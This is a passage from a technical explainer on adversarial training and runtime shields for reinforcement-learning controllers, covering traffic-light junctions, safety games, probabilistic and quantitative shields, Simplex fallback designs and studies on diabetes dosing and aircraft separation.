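After training their Athens controller on evenly spread traffic, Pei and colleagues trained a second neural network to make it fail. Every ten minutes of simulated time, this adversary read the speed and density of traffic at the nine junctions and chose a mixture of the eight patterns. Its reward was the total waiting time. The researchers then froze the adversary and continued to train the controller on the mixtures it chose.

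Retraining reduced the worst average queue from 105.2 cars to 51.3, and the equal-weight average over the eight patterns from 74 to 40. On a ninth pattern that neither controller had trained on, the queue fell from 65.7 to 38.4.

The queue got shorter on every pattern, so the retrained controller did not sacrifice typical performance to improve the worst case. But such a general improvement may not have come from the adversary. The original controller had never trained on the eight patterns, and Pei and colleagues did not retrain a copy on an equal mixture of them for comparison. Episodes also lengthened from 15 minutes in the original training to 2 hours 40 minutes in the retraining, and the tests lasted an hour. Longer episodes alone might have taught the controller to handle queues that take more than 15 minutes to build up.

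The follow-up study, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, removed two of these problems. The original controllers trained on all eleven patterns in turn, in episodes of the same length as in retraining. The adversary also kept learning, so it could adapt as the controller's weaknesses changed. In a simulation of 30 junctions in Monaco, retraining with PPO, a common RL method, cut the worst average queue from 215 cars to 55 and the overall average from 64 to 16.

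The gain depended heavily on the starting point. Controllers trained with another method, MA2C, began with an average queue of only 19 cars. Retraining reduced this to 14 and shortened the worst queue by just 3 per cent. Retraining added 1,000 episodes, or about 1.3 million control decisions, to the original million training steps. The paper leaves longer training of the original controllers to future work, so the extra training alone may account for part of the improvement.

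In both studies the adversary could change where cars came from and went to, but the total number of cars stayed roughly the same. If it could also raise the total, an adversary rewarded for waiting time could simply send as many cars as possible. The controller would then train mostly in gridlock, where even the best commands achieve little. An adversary rewarded for regret would gain less from this, because the lowest achievable waiting time in gridlock is also very high. With only a few candidate loads, a designer can estimate that minimum by training a separate controller at each load, then taking the best result any of them achieves at each load.

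## How a runtime shield decides when to override

A runtime shield checks a controller's commands one at a time and, unlike the choice of training conditions, does not change the controller itself. A safety shield replaces a command that could lead the system to break a rule. A quantitative shield replaces a command when the expected improvement in performance is greater than a penalty for interfering.

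### Rules for a traffic light

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, introduced the idea with a light where a highway crosses a farm road. They set three rules:

1. The two roads must never have green at the same time.
2. Both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
3. Green must not pass from one road to the other without a step in which both have red.

The shield can check the first two rules using only the current command and a signal from the emergency vehicle. The third rule also depends on the previous lights, so the shield has to store which road, if any, had green last.

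A shield that always kept both roads at red would satisfy all three rules, but no car would ever cross. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes a command only when it must, and as little as possible. To test their method, they planted a fault in a controller. If the last car left the farm road at one rare moment, the controller switched green straight from the farm road to the highway. Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault, but a shield that enforces the third rule keeps the highway red for that step whenever the fault occurs.

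After a correction, the shield cannot determine which permitted command the controller would have given without the fault, and this affects how it evaluates the next command. Bloem and colleagues' shield tracks every possibility until later commands rule some out. Its output may differ from the controller's for only a fixed number of steps after each fault. If a second fault occurs within those steps, the shield still enforces the rules but stops minimising its changes. For the three traffic rules, a limit of one step is enough.

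### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Some rules require a shield to act long before anything goes wrong. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, explains how to compute such a shield. The designer writes a model that lists the plant's states, the commands and every state that can follow each command, then marks the states that break the rule as unsafe. The model needs no probabilities. It treats everything the controller can't control, such as arriving cars, as an opponent who may make any move the model allows. The result is a safety game, which the opponent wins if the plant ever reaches an unsafe state.

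A program solves the game backwards, starting with a list of the unsafe states. It repeatedly adds every state in which each available command could lead to a state already on the list, until none are left to add. The remaining states form the winning region, W. From any state in W, at least one command keeps the plant in W whatever the opponent does, so the plant can obey the rule forever. The time needed to compute W grows in proportion to the size of the model. The shield permits command a in state s exactly when every state that can follow is in W.

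Suppose a farm road has room for five waiting cars between a junction and a railway line, and the queue must never reach six. At most one car arrives per step, and each step of green for the farm road lets two cars leave. Once the main road gets a green light, it must keep it for at least three steps.

A queue of six is unsafe. A queue of five is dangerous if the main road's green has to last at least one more step, because another car might arrive. A queue of four is dangerous if that green has to last at least two more steps. No other states are dangerous, because in all the rest the farm road can get its green in time. The table shows the commands the shield permits.

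| Cars waiting on the farm road | May green pass from the farm road to the main road? | After three steps, may the main road keep its green? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or 4 | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | No |

The shield already blocks the change to the main road when three cars are waiting, because there is room for only two more and three steps of red could bring three.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe a shield for a hot-water tank. The level must stay below 100 litres, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, and up to two litres flow in per second. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres and take the level from 94 to 100. The shield is computed from a game with 602 states.

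The calculation covers every command that a controller could issue, so a shield can make a safety property independent of the controller's training. In the railway example, the queue stays below six whether the controller trained in light traffic, in heavy traffic or not at all, provided that the model is right about arrivals and departures.

A controller can perform badly even if the shield never overrides it. One that always gave the farm road a green light would never break the railway rule, so the shield would never correct it, but traffic on the main road would stand still.

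Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield is no stricter than its model requires. Every command it blocks could lead to a violation of the rule, whatever commands followed, in at least one plant consistent with the model. The real plant may behave in fewer ways than the model allows. For instance, if cars on the farm road never arrived in two successive steps, the shield in the table would block some harmless changes.

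The model can be much simpler than the plant because it needs only the features that affect safety. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the model for a delivery drone can leave out the temperature and the destination. They report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, but that real applications may need far larger ones.

### Choosing the replacement

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses a command. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of permitted commands to choose from. A post-shield checks the controller's command and replaces it if necessary. Only a post-shield works with any finished controller, because a pre-shield requires a controller that can accept a list.

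When several commands are safe, a post-shield also needs a way to pick one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that any choice is safe as long as it keeps the plant in the winning region. The choice can still greatly affect performance. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the controller rank its commands so that the shield can issue the highest-ranked safe one. A controller that learns value estimates already has such a ranking. At a junction with only two commands, a shield that blocks one has to issue the other.

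### Switching to a backup controller

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance, its general term for mechanisms that alter unsafe commands during operation. The term covers shields, but also many systems that instead hand control to a backup controller.

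The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that is safe, and a monitor that chooses between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the monitor's rule as

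u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in C_S, and u_b otherwise.

Here u_des is the main controller's command, u_b is the backup's command, u_act is the command that reaches the plant, and C_S is the set of safe states.

C_S has to be smaller than the set of states that currently obey the rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, traveling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but no command can stop it in time.

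The safe set also depends on the backup. A safety shield uses all the states from which some sequence of commands can keep the plant safe. A Simplex monitor uses only the states from which one particular backup controller can keep it safe, and these may be far fewer. Suppose the backup at the railway junction is a fixed-time plan that can take two more steps to give the farm road green. The backup then has to take over when three cars are waiting, because two more might arrive before the light changes. The safety shield could leave the main road's light green until five were waiting.

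*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robots. If the engineers underestimate the region from which the backup can recover, the monitor switches too early and wastes some of the main controller's performance. If they overestimate it, the system is unsafe. Jäger and colleagues address this by using several backup controllers and working out the safe region for the robot's current conditions from precalculated results. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most.

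Safety filters and blending systems are two alternatives to a complete switch. A safety filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the plant safe, but near the edge of the safe set it can turn on and off rapidly and wear out motors. A blending system sends the plant a weighted mixture of both controllers' commands, although the two can cancel each other out. Both methods suit commands that can change by small amounts, such as speed or steering angle, but not those for a traffic light, which has no setting halfway between green for north-south and green for east-west.

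### Limiting the probability of a violation

Absolute safety is sometimes impossible. If a drone's sensors can fail at any moment, an opponent who controls the failures can always cause a crash, and the winning region is empty. A probabilistic shield instead permits a command if the risk it creates is low enough. Könighofer and colleagues define that risk as the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps, given that the plant first carries out the command. It follows from the formula

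risk_h(s, a) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · min over a′ of risk_(h−1)(s′, a′),

where p is the probability that state s′ follows. An unsafe state counts as a risk of 1, and any other state counts as 0 once no steps remain. The shield permits the command if the result is at most a chosen limit, ε. The number of steps has to be finite because even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain if the plant runs for long enough.

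In the railway example, suppose a car arrives with probability 0.2 in each step, independently of earlier arrivals. If green passes to the main road when three cars are waiting, the queue reaches six only if a car arrives in each of the next three steps, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. With four cars waiting, two arrivals are enough, and the probability rises to 10.4 per cent. A probabilistic shield with a limit of 1 per cent would therefore permit the change with three cars waiting, which the safety shield blocks, but not with four. If the probability of an arrival were 0.5, the risk with three cars waiting would be 12.5 per cent. The designer of a probabilistic shield therefore has to know how busy the road is, not just the maximum number of cars that can arrive, which is enough for a safety shield.

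The limit applies to each command separately, so the total risk can be much higher. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has a safe command and another that causes an accident 10 per cent of the time. The aim is to keep the probability of an accident within four steps at or below 10 per cent. The shield permits the risky command at every step, because the controller could use the safe one from then on. A controller that chose the risky command all four times would have an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. A shield could also count the risks that the controller has already taken, but such shields tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

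A fixed limit can also leave the controller with no permitted command. The shield in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by comparing each command with the safest one available. It permits a command if δ times its risk is no more than the lowest risk, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose three commands have risks of 4, 7 and 10 per cent. A fixed limit of 3 per cent would block them all. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits the first two, because neither has more than twice the lowest risk. This rule always permits at least one command, but it sets no upper limit on risk.

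In the same study, the shield calculates risks during operation, before the next decision is due, instead of storing an answer for every state in advance. In a two-player version of the computer game Snake, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. For a similar problem, an earlier team took about six hours to prepare a complete table for 10 steps. The calculation time grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this method suits plants that make decisions fairly slowly or need to look only a short way ahead.

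### Putting a price on interference

A controller that performs poorly usually breaks no rule. Even a rule such as "every road eventually gets a green light" is hard to enforce, because a light that has been red for an hour might still change in the next second. A shield that steps in might override a controller that was about to change the light itself. Könighofer and colleagues mention assigning one penalty to the bad behaviour and another to the interference as one way to decide when to act.

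The shield in the 2019 traffic-light experiment, which used controllers trained on different shares of through traffic, has an abstraction, two scores and a weight.

The abstraction works like the simple crossroads described earlier, with all 16 combinations of new arrivals equally likely. A designer who expects heavier traffic on some roads can give each road its own arrival probability. The abstraction counts at most k cars on each approach, so with k = 6 it treats a queue of 60 as a queue of 6. A larger k makes the abstraction more accurate but also makes the shield bigger.

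The behaviour score, Beh, is a cost for the state of the junction. In most of the experiments, it was the imbalance between the two directions,

|(a_N + a_S) − (a_E + a_W)|,

where a_N is the number of cars waiting to the north, and so on. The state (4, 1, 2, 0), for example, costs 5. The imbalance is only a stand-in for total waiting time, and an imperfect one, because a junction with six cars on every approach has an imbalance of zero. Another score they describe is the length of the longest queue.

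The interference score, Int, is 1 at each step where the shield changes the controller's command and 0 otherwise. Its long-run average is the interference rate. Both scores can also depend on earlier steps. A designer might set a penalty of 1 for the first override and 2 for each one that directly follows, which favours short interventions, or add a penalty for lights that change too often. Weighted automata express these penalties. They are small machines that process the sequence of states and commands and add a penalty at every step.

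The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of interference relative to behaviour. The best shield is the one that achieves the value

inf over shields of sup over controllers of E[λ·Int + (1 − λ)·Beh],

where Int and Beh now stand for long-run averages and E is the average over random arrivals. For any one shield, the supremum ("sup") is the highest cost that any controller could cause. The infimum ("inf") is the lowest value of that worst cost that a choice of shield can achieve.

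This makes the problem a game between the controller and the shield. At each step the controller issues a command, the shield keeps or changes it, and which cars arrive is random. The controller acts to raise the cost, and the shield acts to lower it. The controller takes the place of the arriving cars, which were the opponent in the safety game.

A designer who treats the controller as an adversary doesn't need to know anything about its network, training or faults. The researchers admit that this assumption is crude, because a real controller usually serves much the same aim as the shield. The shield may therefore override a command that a competent controller would have corrected a step later. The designer can partly compensate by choosing a high λ for a good controller, which penalises interference more heavily, and a low λ for a poor one.

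### One decision, worked through

Suppose six cars are waiting north-south (NS) and two east-west (EW), each green light lets two cars through, and no new cars arrive. The controller selects a green light for EW.

| | Queues afterwards | Imbalance | Interference | Cost of this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep EW | 6 and 0 | 6 | 0 | 6(1 − λ) |
| Override with NS | 4 and 2 | 2 | 1 | λ + 2(1 − λ) |

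The shield overrides a command when the penalty for overriding, λ + 2(1 − λ), is less than the penalty for keeping the command, 6(1 − λ). This happens when λ is below 0.8. At λ = 0.4, the penalty is 1.6 for overriding and 3.6 for keeping the command, so the shield overrides. At λ = 0.9, the penalties are 1.1 and 0.6, so the shield lets the command pass even though the command serves the shorter queues.

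More generally, if an override reduces the imbalance by g, it is worthwhile in a single step when λ is below g/(1 + g). For a reduction of one car, the threshold is 0.5. The threshold also depends on the units. If the designer counted the imbalance in pairs of cars, the reduction in the table would be 2 instead of 4, and the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. A shield with the same λ can therefore override the controller in one design but not in another. In the researchers' first experiment, shields with λ above about 0.5 never overrode the controller, and the threshold differed in other set-ups.

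The real shield minimises the long-run average cost rather than the cost of one step, so it also accounts for how an override affects later queues. Suppose the controller commands east-west a second time and the shield allows it. The imbalance after the two steps is 6 and 6 if the shield also allowed the first command, but 2 and 4 if it overrode it. The override therefore reduces the total imbalance by 6, compared with 4 when only the first step is counted, and is worthwhile for any λ below about 0.86. With random arrivals and no final step, the calculation is too long to do by hand, so a program has to solve the game.

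### Why a table is enough

In games of this kind, the shield always has a best strategy that depends only on the present position, which includes any of the junction's history needed to compute the scores, such as whether the last step was an override. The designer can therefore store the shield as a look-up table with one answer for each combination of abstract state, score memory and controller command. If the abstraction has n₁ states and the two scores have n₂ and n₃ memory states, the table has n₁ · n₂ · n₃ entries for each possible command.

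The traffic-light scores need no memory, and each junction has two commands. The researchers report a table of 2,592 entries for k = 6, which equals 6⁴ × 2, so each queue evidently had six possible values. Their formal definition allows seven, from 0 to 6, which would give 4,802 entries. The difference hardly matters in practice, because either table is tiny. The shield took up about 60 kilobytes, compared with about 3 megabytes for the controller, and each junction had its own copy of the shield.

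Computing the table is harder than using it, since the shield only has to look up one entry per step. Strategy iteration produced the table. It starts with any strategy for the shield and improves it repeatedly until no change lowers the cost. No known method is guaranteed to solve such games in polynomial time, and strategy iteration could in principle take exponentially long. In practice it usually needs only a few rounds, and the calculation took minutes.

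## Whether a shield makes the training choice matter less

A safety shield can enforce a rule whatever traffic the controller trained on, and the proof is short. It is harder to tell whether a shield also makes different controllers perform more alike. The theory sets only a loose limit on how much their performance can differ, and the experimental results are mixed. One shield narrowed the performance gap between traffic-light controllers, while another widened it between controllers for diabetes treatment.

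### The argument for safety

The proof uses the winning region W described earlier. When the plant is in W, there is always at least one command that is certain to keep it there, and the shield allows only such commands. The plant is therefore still in W at the next step, where the same reasoning applies.

Nothing in this argument depends on how the controller chose its command, so the training traffic can't affect whether the plant obeys the rule.

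The argument assumes that the model includes everything the plant can do, that the shield reads the plant's state correctly, and that a safe command is available and takes effect. In the railway example, the shield lets the main road have the green light when two cars are waiting on the farm road, because at most three more can arrive before the light may change back, which keeps the queue below the forbidden six. If two cars can arrive in one step, the queue could reach eight. If a detector misses one of three waiting cars, the shield permits the same change, and three arrivals bring the queue to six.

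Training matters again once a premise fails. With the faulty detector, a controller that learned to clear the farm road early would rarely change the light while three cars were waiting there. A controller that learned to favour the main road would often try to, and each attempt could break the rule.

Even when the premises hold, the guarantee covers only the rule. Training can still affect how often the shield has to intervene and how long cars wait.

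Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, prove a weaker result for a shield that has to learn how the plant behaves. Their plants are simulated robots that avoid obstacles while gravity, friction and other physical properties vary. The shield predicts where each command would take the robot. For any controller, the long-run share of time steps with a violation is at most

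δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the probability that a prediction is wrong by more than the shield allows for, and ε is the risk that remains when the predictions are good enough, for instance because no safe command is available. The researchers aimed for a δ of 2 per cent. If ε is zero, violations then occur in at most 2 per cent of steps. If ε is 10 per cent, the limit rises to 11.8 per cent.

The guarantee still depends partly on training, because ε can differ between controllers even though the formula is the same. The shield samples several commands from the controller, rather than searching all possible commands, and chooses among those that pass its safety check. None may pass if the controller is badly trained, in which case the shield issues the one with the best safety score.

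Kwon and colleagues also tested the shield outside the training conditions. During training, the physical properties varied between 0.3 and 1.7 on the researchers' scale. In the test, they lay between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and there were more obstacles. Shielded controllers committed few violations and performed well, especially if their training had also discouraged risky commands. The test shows that a shield can help in unfamiliar conditions. But it can't show whether the choice of training range matters less with a shield, because all the controllers had trained on the same range.

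### The argument for performance

A quantitative shield also comes with a guarantee that covers every controller. Let V be the value of the best shield, which is the highest combined cost that any controller could cause with that shield in place. Then every controller satisfies

λ·Int + (1 − λ)·Beh ≤ V,

where Int is the interference rate, Beh is the average imbalance between the queues and λ is the weight on interference. The interference rate can't be negative, so

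Beh ≤ V/(1 − λ).

If V is 1.2 and λ is 0.4, for example, the average imbalance is at most two cars, whatever traffic the controller trained on.

The same definitions also limit the spread. Let B* be the lowest average imbalance that any policy could achieve. One possible shield ignores the controller and always issues the commands of that best policy. It changes at most one command per step, so its combined cost is at most λ + (1 − λ)B*. The best shield does at least as well in the worst case, and no combination of shield and controller can have an imbalance below B*. Every controller running with the best shield therefore satisfies

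B* ≤ Beh ≤ B* + λ/(1 − λ).

At λ = 0.4, the average imbalances of any two shielded controllers differ by at most 0.67 cars. The limit is 0.11 cars at λ = 0.1 and 4 cars at λ = 0.8. These figures assume that the score counts cars and that each override carries a penalty of 1.

A shield can limit the spread without reducing it. Suppose that B* is 1 and λ is 0.4, so that all shielded controllers end up between 1 and 1.67. If two controllers have imbalances of 1.1 and 5 without a shield, the shield must reduce the spread from 3.9 to at most 0.67. But if they start at 1.1 and 1.2, the shield could move them to 1.0 and 1.6 and stay within the limit, increasing the spread from 0.1 to 0.6. The shield is designed for the worst possible controller, so its guarantee is of little use if all the real ones are reasonably good.

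The guarantee also applies only to imbalance in the abstraction, while a designer wants short waiting times at the real junction. The 2019 paper on the traffic-light experiment notes that it makes no assumptions about how closely the abstraction matches the plant, so it cannot guarantee performance on the road. Only experiments can show whether a shield reduces the spread in waiting times.

### Results at the traffic lights

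The researchers first tested a single controller with a range of shields, each computed for a different λ. The simulated traffic was similar to the controller's training traffic. For most values of λ, the shield changed well under 10 per cent of the commands.

Total waiting time followed a U-shaped curve as λ increased. When λ was small, overrides carried little penalty, so the shield intervened often and cars waited longer. The researchers expected this because the shield is much simpler than the controller and makes worse decisions. When λ was above about 0.5, the shield never intervened, so waiting time was the same as with the controller alone. At intermediate values such as 0.4, cars waited less than with the controller alone. This surprised the researchers because the controller was running in the traffic it had trained on.

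The curve shows that as λ falls towards zero, the guaranteed limit on the spread gets tighter but waiting times get longer. A designer who chose λ to make controllers as similar as possible would therefore make them all perform poorly.

The threshold of 0.5 also suggests the limit of 0.67 cars may not apply to the actual shields. In the abstraction, a controller that kept north-south at red forever would cause an imbalance of about 11 cars. If the score counted cars, the best shield would have to override such a controller at λ = 0.5 and at much higher values. Either the score is scaled differently, or the controller never reached a state where an override was worthwhile.

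They then simulated a rush hour by greatly increasing the north-south traffic. They kept the same controller, which had trained on evenly spread arrivals, but recomputed the shield with a higher penalty for cars waiting to the north and south. The new shield therefore contained information about the rush hour that the controller lacked. It reduced waiting time for most values of λ below 0.7, and by more than in the first experiment. The researchers found that changing the penalties worked better than raising the arrival probabilities in the abstraction. The experiment shows that a designer can correct for the wrong training traffic without retraining the controller, but not that a shield can do so when nobody knows which road will be busy.

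The researchers tested the spread itself with the six controllers trained on different shares of through traffic. They ran each controller at all six shares, with and without one of the shields from the first experiment. They had computed this shield for λ = 0.4 and did not adjust it to any of the controllers or traffic shares. The shield consistently reduced waiting time and made the spread much smaller at every share. The researchers conclude that with a shield, it makes little difference which share a designer trains on.

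The researchers show the sizes of the spreads only in a chart and describe no repeated training runs. Luck in training is a smaller problem here than in the comparison between Controller-0.9 and Controller-0.65, because the same six controllers ran with and without the shield. If some had unlucky training runs, this affected both spreads. But the six shares all come from the same controllers, so they are not independent tests, and another six controllers might benefit less from the shield.

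A single bad controller could also account for most of the spread. Suppose five controllers have costs between 100 and 110 and the sixth has a cost of 200. A shield that cut the sixth controller's cost to 115 and left the others alone would reduce the spread from 100 to 15, but training traffic would affect the other five as much as before. The shield in the experiment also helped the other controllers, but the researchers do not report how much of the narrowing came from the worst one.

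In another of their experiments, a shield kept traffic flowing even under the controller that had brought the city's traffic to a standstill by holding the main road at red. The shield changed only 20 commands in the whole simulation. It used the ordinary score for imbalance, without a specific rule against permanent red lights. That score rises as cars build up on one road, until reducing the imbalance outweighs the penalty for overriding the controller.

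The small number of overrides suggests that a few green lights from the shield brought the queues back to a state the controller could handle. If the controller had kept choosing red for the rest of the simulation, the shield would have had to keep intervening. The same process might reduce the spread more generally. By keeping queues short, a shield would prevent a controller trained in light traffic from facing long queues, which it was not trained on. The researchers did not test this explanation. Doing so would require a record of the states each controller visited.

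They also used shields to change what a finished controller was good at. One shield gave priority to buses. At low values of λ, buses waited less and traffic as a whole waited longer, so a designer could use λ to set how much priority buses got. In a city with four junctions, a controller trained to reduce total waiting time let queues build up at individual junctions, and shields there prevented this. In both cases the shield made up for something missing from the training reward, which is also part of the training choice.

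### A shield that widened the spread

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) compared controllers that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes, using eight learning algorithms designed to respect safety limits. Each algorithm trained on a single patient for each diabetes type and age group. The researchers then tested the controllers on nine other patients, for seven simulated days instead of the one used in training.

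The main score was time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Higher is better, unlike with the costs used so far. Without a shield, seven of the algorithms scored between 83 and 89 per cent on the training patients but only 74 to 78 per cent on the other patients. The eighth, PCPO, scored below 40 per cent on both.

The researchers' shield uses a neural network to forecast each patient's glucose. It pairs each of the controller's highest-rated insulin doses with every possible meal size. It then makes the controller unlikely to choose pairs that would take glucose too low or too high, though the controller can still do so. If glucose has already fallen below 60, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates immediately.

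The shield raised time in range in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and patient group, but the spread between algorithms also grew. The table gives the spread in percentage points, with unshielded scores calculated by subtracting the reported gains from the shielded scores.

| Patients | All eight algorithms, no shield | All eight, shield | Without PCPO, no shield | Without PCPO, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
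| Type 1 | 45.5 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 13.1 |
| Type 2, with insulin pump | 39.9 | 51.4 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| Type 2, without pump | 38.7 | 40.5 | 8.1 | 12.2 |

The exact increases are uncertain because the reported margin for one algorithm is as much as ten points, but the spread grew in all three groups, with or without PCPO. The training choice here was the algorithm rather than the patient, so the result does not directly contradict the traffic-light experiment, but it shows that a shield can improve most controllers and still make the choice between them matter more.

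The likely reason is that this shield, like the one for robots, picks from the controller's own suggestions. It can remove the risky doses when a good controller offers several reasonable ones, but it can do little when all the suggestions are poor. Among type 2 patients with pumps, the two algorithms with the best unshielded scores each gained about 14 points, while PCPO gained 2. However, one of the weaker algorithms gained 13. The traffic-light shield, by contrast, can always issue the junction's other command, however little the controller favours it.

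Kwon and colleagues also tried a simpler shield that overrides commands according to fixed limits on glucose and active insulin. This shield could do better than the forecasting shield when the controller was very poor, because it did not depend on the controller's suggestions. With better controllers, it often did worse than no shield. It responded to high glucose with large insulin doses, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which raised glucose again.

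### Voting and fallback policies

Two methods other than the kinds of shields described above protect a controller in unfamiliar conditions. One takes a vote among slightly different versions of the controller's decision, and the other switches to a simple policy when queues get too long.

Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, used voting to keep aircraft apart on fixed routes that cross. The controller commands each aircraft to slow down, keep its speed or accelerate. Before each decision, their module makes five copies of the controller's inputs and adds small random errors to each. It runs the neural network five times on each copy, randomly switching off some of its units each time, to produce one command per copy. The aircraft follows the most common of the five commands.

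The researchers trained one controller on a simple set of routes, with a new aircraft on each route every three to six minutes. They tested it on three more complex sets, called B, C and D, in heavier traffic (an aircraft every 2.6 to 3 minutes) and lighter traffic (every 6 to 10 minutes). The score is the number of aircraft that leave the area without coming within three nautical miles of another, averaged over 50 simulations.

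| Routes | Heavy traffic, controller alone | Heavy traffic, with voting | Light traffic, controller alone | Light traffic, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 22.60 | 26.40 | 27.40 | 27.83 |
| C | 18.80 | 29.20 | 28.00 | 30.00 |
| D | 20.87 | 24.40 | 26.17 | 26.80 |

On routes C, the difference between light and heavy traffic shrank from 9.2 aircraft to 0.8. Voting helped far more in heavy traffic, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the controller's poor performance there. Light traffic also left less room for improvement, because the maximum score appears to be 30, which would allow a gain of only two aircraft on routes C.

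These results cover one controller in different traffic, so they do not show how much results differ between training choices. The module has no safety rule or model of the airspace. All its commands come from the controller's own network, and if the network makes the same mistake in most of its 25 runs, the vote will usually repeat it. Unlike a safety shield, voting therefore can't make safety independent of training.

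*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) uses a fallback policy in a simulated computer system with ten servers of different speeds. The controller sends each request to a server and decides how long to wait before sending a duplicate to another. Duplicates help when a server is slow, but they add load, and too many can overwhelm the system.

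If any server's queue reaches 100 requests, the fallback policy takes over and sends each new request to the shortest queue, without duplicates, until all the queues are empty. This design is closer to the Simplex architecture than to a safety shield, because it responds to a queue that is already too long instead of checking each command in advance. The fallback can clear the queues only if the total load is below the servers' capacity.

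The researchers suddenly altered the mix of request sizes, later doubled the arrival rate just as suddenly, and finally shuffled the server speeds without warning. After each change, the controller's policy no longer suited the system and the longest queue soon passed 100. The fallback kept it below 300, and the average response time stayed under 100 milliseconds. In a separate test without the fallback, a controller just starting to learn let the queues grow without limit.

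The fallback limited the damage from outdated training, but it did not restore good performance by itself. Performance recovered because the controller kept learning during operation, with an extra penalty whenever the fallback was active. A controller with a fixed policy would have kept filling the queues and handing control to the fallback.

Mao and colleagues also ran the fallback policy alone. It kept the system stable, but the slowest requests took much longer than they did under the learned policies. After adapting, the controller beat the best fixed rule they tried by 9.8 per cent on one workload and 11.5 per cent on another.

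### A shield that ignores the controller

A small spread in results between controllers is not enough to show that a shield is useful. If a system always uses its fallback policy, the training choice is irrelevant. No controller has any influence, so they all produce the same result and the spread is zero. The same is true of a shield that runs a junction on a fixed timetable or holds every light at red.

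The table compares three arrangements for the same group of controllers in the same traffic, using invented costs.

| | Best controller | Worst controller | Spread | Commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 40 | 70 | 30 | 0% |
| Occasional shield | 38 | 46 | 8 | 3–9% |
| Shield that ignores the controller | 65 | 65 | 0 | 30–60% |

Even the worst controller has a much lower cost with the occasional shield than with the last arrangement, so a designer who chose the last arrangement by looking only at the spread would be making a mistake. A high interference rate is a further warning, because it means the shield is making many of the decisions.

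The interference rate counts only the commands that the shield changes, so a low rate does not show that the controller contributes anything. If a controller happens to agree with the shield 95 per cent of the time, the rate is 5 per cent, even if the shield always ignores the controller's command. To find out whether the controller contributes, a designer can run the shield's own policy alone and compare its performance with that of the shielded controller.

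The traffic-light experiment includes something close to this comparison. When λ is near zero, overrides carry almost no penalty, so the shield largely determines the lights, and in the first experiment this made waiting times longer. At λ = 0.4, waiting times were shorter than with the controller alone. The combination therefore worked better than either the controller or the shield by itself, at least for that controller in its training traffic. In the test of the spread, the shield reduced both the six controllers' waiting times and the differences between them, but the researchers did not report interference rates.

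In the diabetes study, the spread is misleading in the opposite direction. It grew mainly because the good controllers improved, which is no reason to reject the shield. For a designer who wants protection from a bad training choice, the relevant result is that of the worst controller, PCPO, which the shield helped very little. Its time in range fell by 0.1 points for type 1 patients, and rose by 2.0 points for type 2 patients with pumps and 2.9 points for those without.

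## What the shield depends on instead

A shield can make the training traffic matter less, but its decisions depend on the designer's model of the plant, the chosen scores and the sensors. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) warn in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* that a shield with an inaccurate model may interfere unnecessarily, and that both performance and the interference score can suffer.

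A rough model can be good enough for a shield. The shield in the 2019 traffic-light experiment treated all combinations of arriving cars as equally likely, yet it shortened waiting times at all six shares of through traffic tested. Larger errors in the model can cause a shield to miss useful overrides or make harmful ones.

### Errors in the model, the scores and the sensors

At the simple crossroads described earlier, a green light lets one car leave each of the two approaches it serves. Two cars are waiting on every approach, and the controller selects green for north-south. The table shows the imbalance one step later for two patterns of arrivals with the same total traffic.

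| Arrivals during the step | Shield keeps north-south | Shield overrides with east-west |
|---|---|---|
| One car on each road | 2 | 2 |
| Two cars on the east-west road | 4 | 0 |

A shield that predicts balanced traffic calculates no benefit from an override. If both cars arrive on the east-west road, it leaves an imbalance that an override could have removed completely. A shield that predicts both cars on the east-west road overrides the controller even when traffic is balanced and the override gains nothing.

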